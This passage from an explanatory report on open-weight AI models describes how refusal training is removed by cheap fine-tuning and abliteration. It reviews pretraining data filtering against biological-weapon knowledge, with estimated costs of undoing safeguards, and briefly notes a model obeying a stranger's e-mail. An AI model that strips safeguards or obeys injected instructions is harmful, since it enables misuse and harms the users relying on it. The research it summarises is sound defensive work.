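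Five of the 21 were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against such attacks. The most resistant version's worst-case score was only 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, and its general test score was about 0.18 instead of 0.45. Size didn't help either, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 after the researchers trained an adapter on 64 harmful examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that undoing current defences of this kind takes dozens of examples and only minutes.

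Most people who want such a model can download one of the thousands of abliterated models instead of training their own. Some misuse is already widespread. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

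A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it refuses to share, which is partly why refusal training is so easy to undo. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and Oxford University tried to keep models from learning such knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons.

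They filtered the training text in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms typical of risky biology. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model read the rest and removed those it judged dangerous. The strictest version skipped this stage and removed all of them.

The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training, and scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected after training.

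The filtered models also still lacked knowledge of the subject after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, although this fine-tuning quickly broke the defences that the researchers had added after training. A deployer willing to take precautions could therefore fine-tune a filtered model without accidentally restoring what the developer had left out.

When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, filtered models could still use it, so a search tool would make up for some of the missing knowledge. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text helped against this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

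Casper and colleagues observe that enough training can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal more expensive. Measured that way, the result looks less impressive in dollars than in training steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks on the filtered models would take about ten hours on a single modern graphics card and cost about $50. They estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost under $100 for somebody who has the skill and a suitable collection of texts, which may be the harder part to get.

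The team, which included researchers from the same UK institute, ran its own experiments on models that predict the properties of proteins. Training without viral proteins made the models worse at predictions about viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, which cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

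Newer methods make removed knowledge even harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A 1.8-billion-parameter model filtered this way needed 13 times as much retraining to recover as one that had learned the material and then "unlearned" it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out documents and also regularly adjusted the model during training to predict those documents worse. Using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, they found that their 1-billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical text, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone.

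That is a twentyfold improvement, but on a very small number. At 6 calculations per parameter per token, 2.09 million tokens take about 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations, or roughly two minutes on a graphics card that sustains 100 trillion a second. The trend is more encouraging, because the advantage over filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold as the models became nine times larger. Nobody knows yet whether it keeps growing at the size of the models people misuse.

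Filtering also works against only some dangers. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole scientific fields but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, and they cite a test in which it was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It would not protect the clinic's calendar, because a model can obey a stranger's e-mail without knowing any particular subject that a developer could filter out.

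### The two kinds of harm compared

| | Unintended flaws | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate? | The deployer, and often the developer, the repackager and library maintainers | The original developer, before release; the deployer will resist |
| Does a fix exist? | For most software flaws; only in part for prompt injection and backdoors | In part, for knowledge of a scientific field; current refusal training is easy to remove |
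| Does it stay in place? | Usually, unless it causes trouble or a later change weakens it | Until somebody retrains the model or downloads a copy that another person has altered |

The first row is less favourable to the agencies than it may seem, because preventing unintended flaws requires thousands of busy people to each make a small effort. Few people respond to the conversion requests, even when doing so takes one click. Filtering training data is a large effort, but only a handful of developers need to make it, and they can decide to do so without asking anyone downstream.

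But partial adoption of precautions helps much more against unintended flaws than against misuse. If 30% of deployers refuse pickle files, those deployers are protected from hostile pickle files whatever the other 70% do. Safeguards against misuse can fail for everybody once one person publishes an altered copy, and with enough downloads someone almost certainly will. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 people download a model and each has a 0.1% chance of removing its safeguards and sharing the result, the chance that nobody does is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000.

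The evidence also differs in kind, because experiments on misuse measure what a determined expert can do to a model and studies of precautions measure what ordinary developers do. An expert who set out to secure the clinic's assistant would do far better than the average GitHub project, and many would-be criminals would fall short of the results in *TamperBench*, at least until they found a ready-made model.

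Some protections are worth supplying even though they do almost nothing to prevent misuse. For example, a developer can release a content filter with a model. The UK AI Security Institute considers such filters trivially easy to disable, but useful against accidents and as components for other developers' products. Similarly, a clear warning on the page of an abliterated model would help a criminal find the model, but it could also stop the clinic's contractor from choosing it by mistake if the contractor is one of the 40% of users who say they read the labels.
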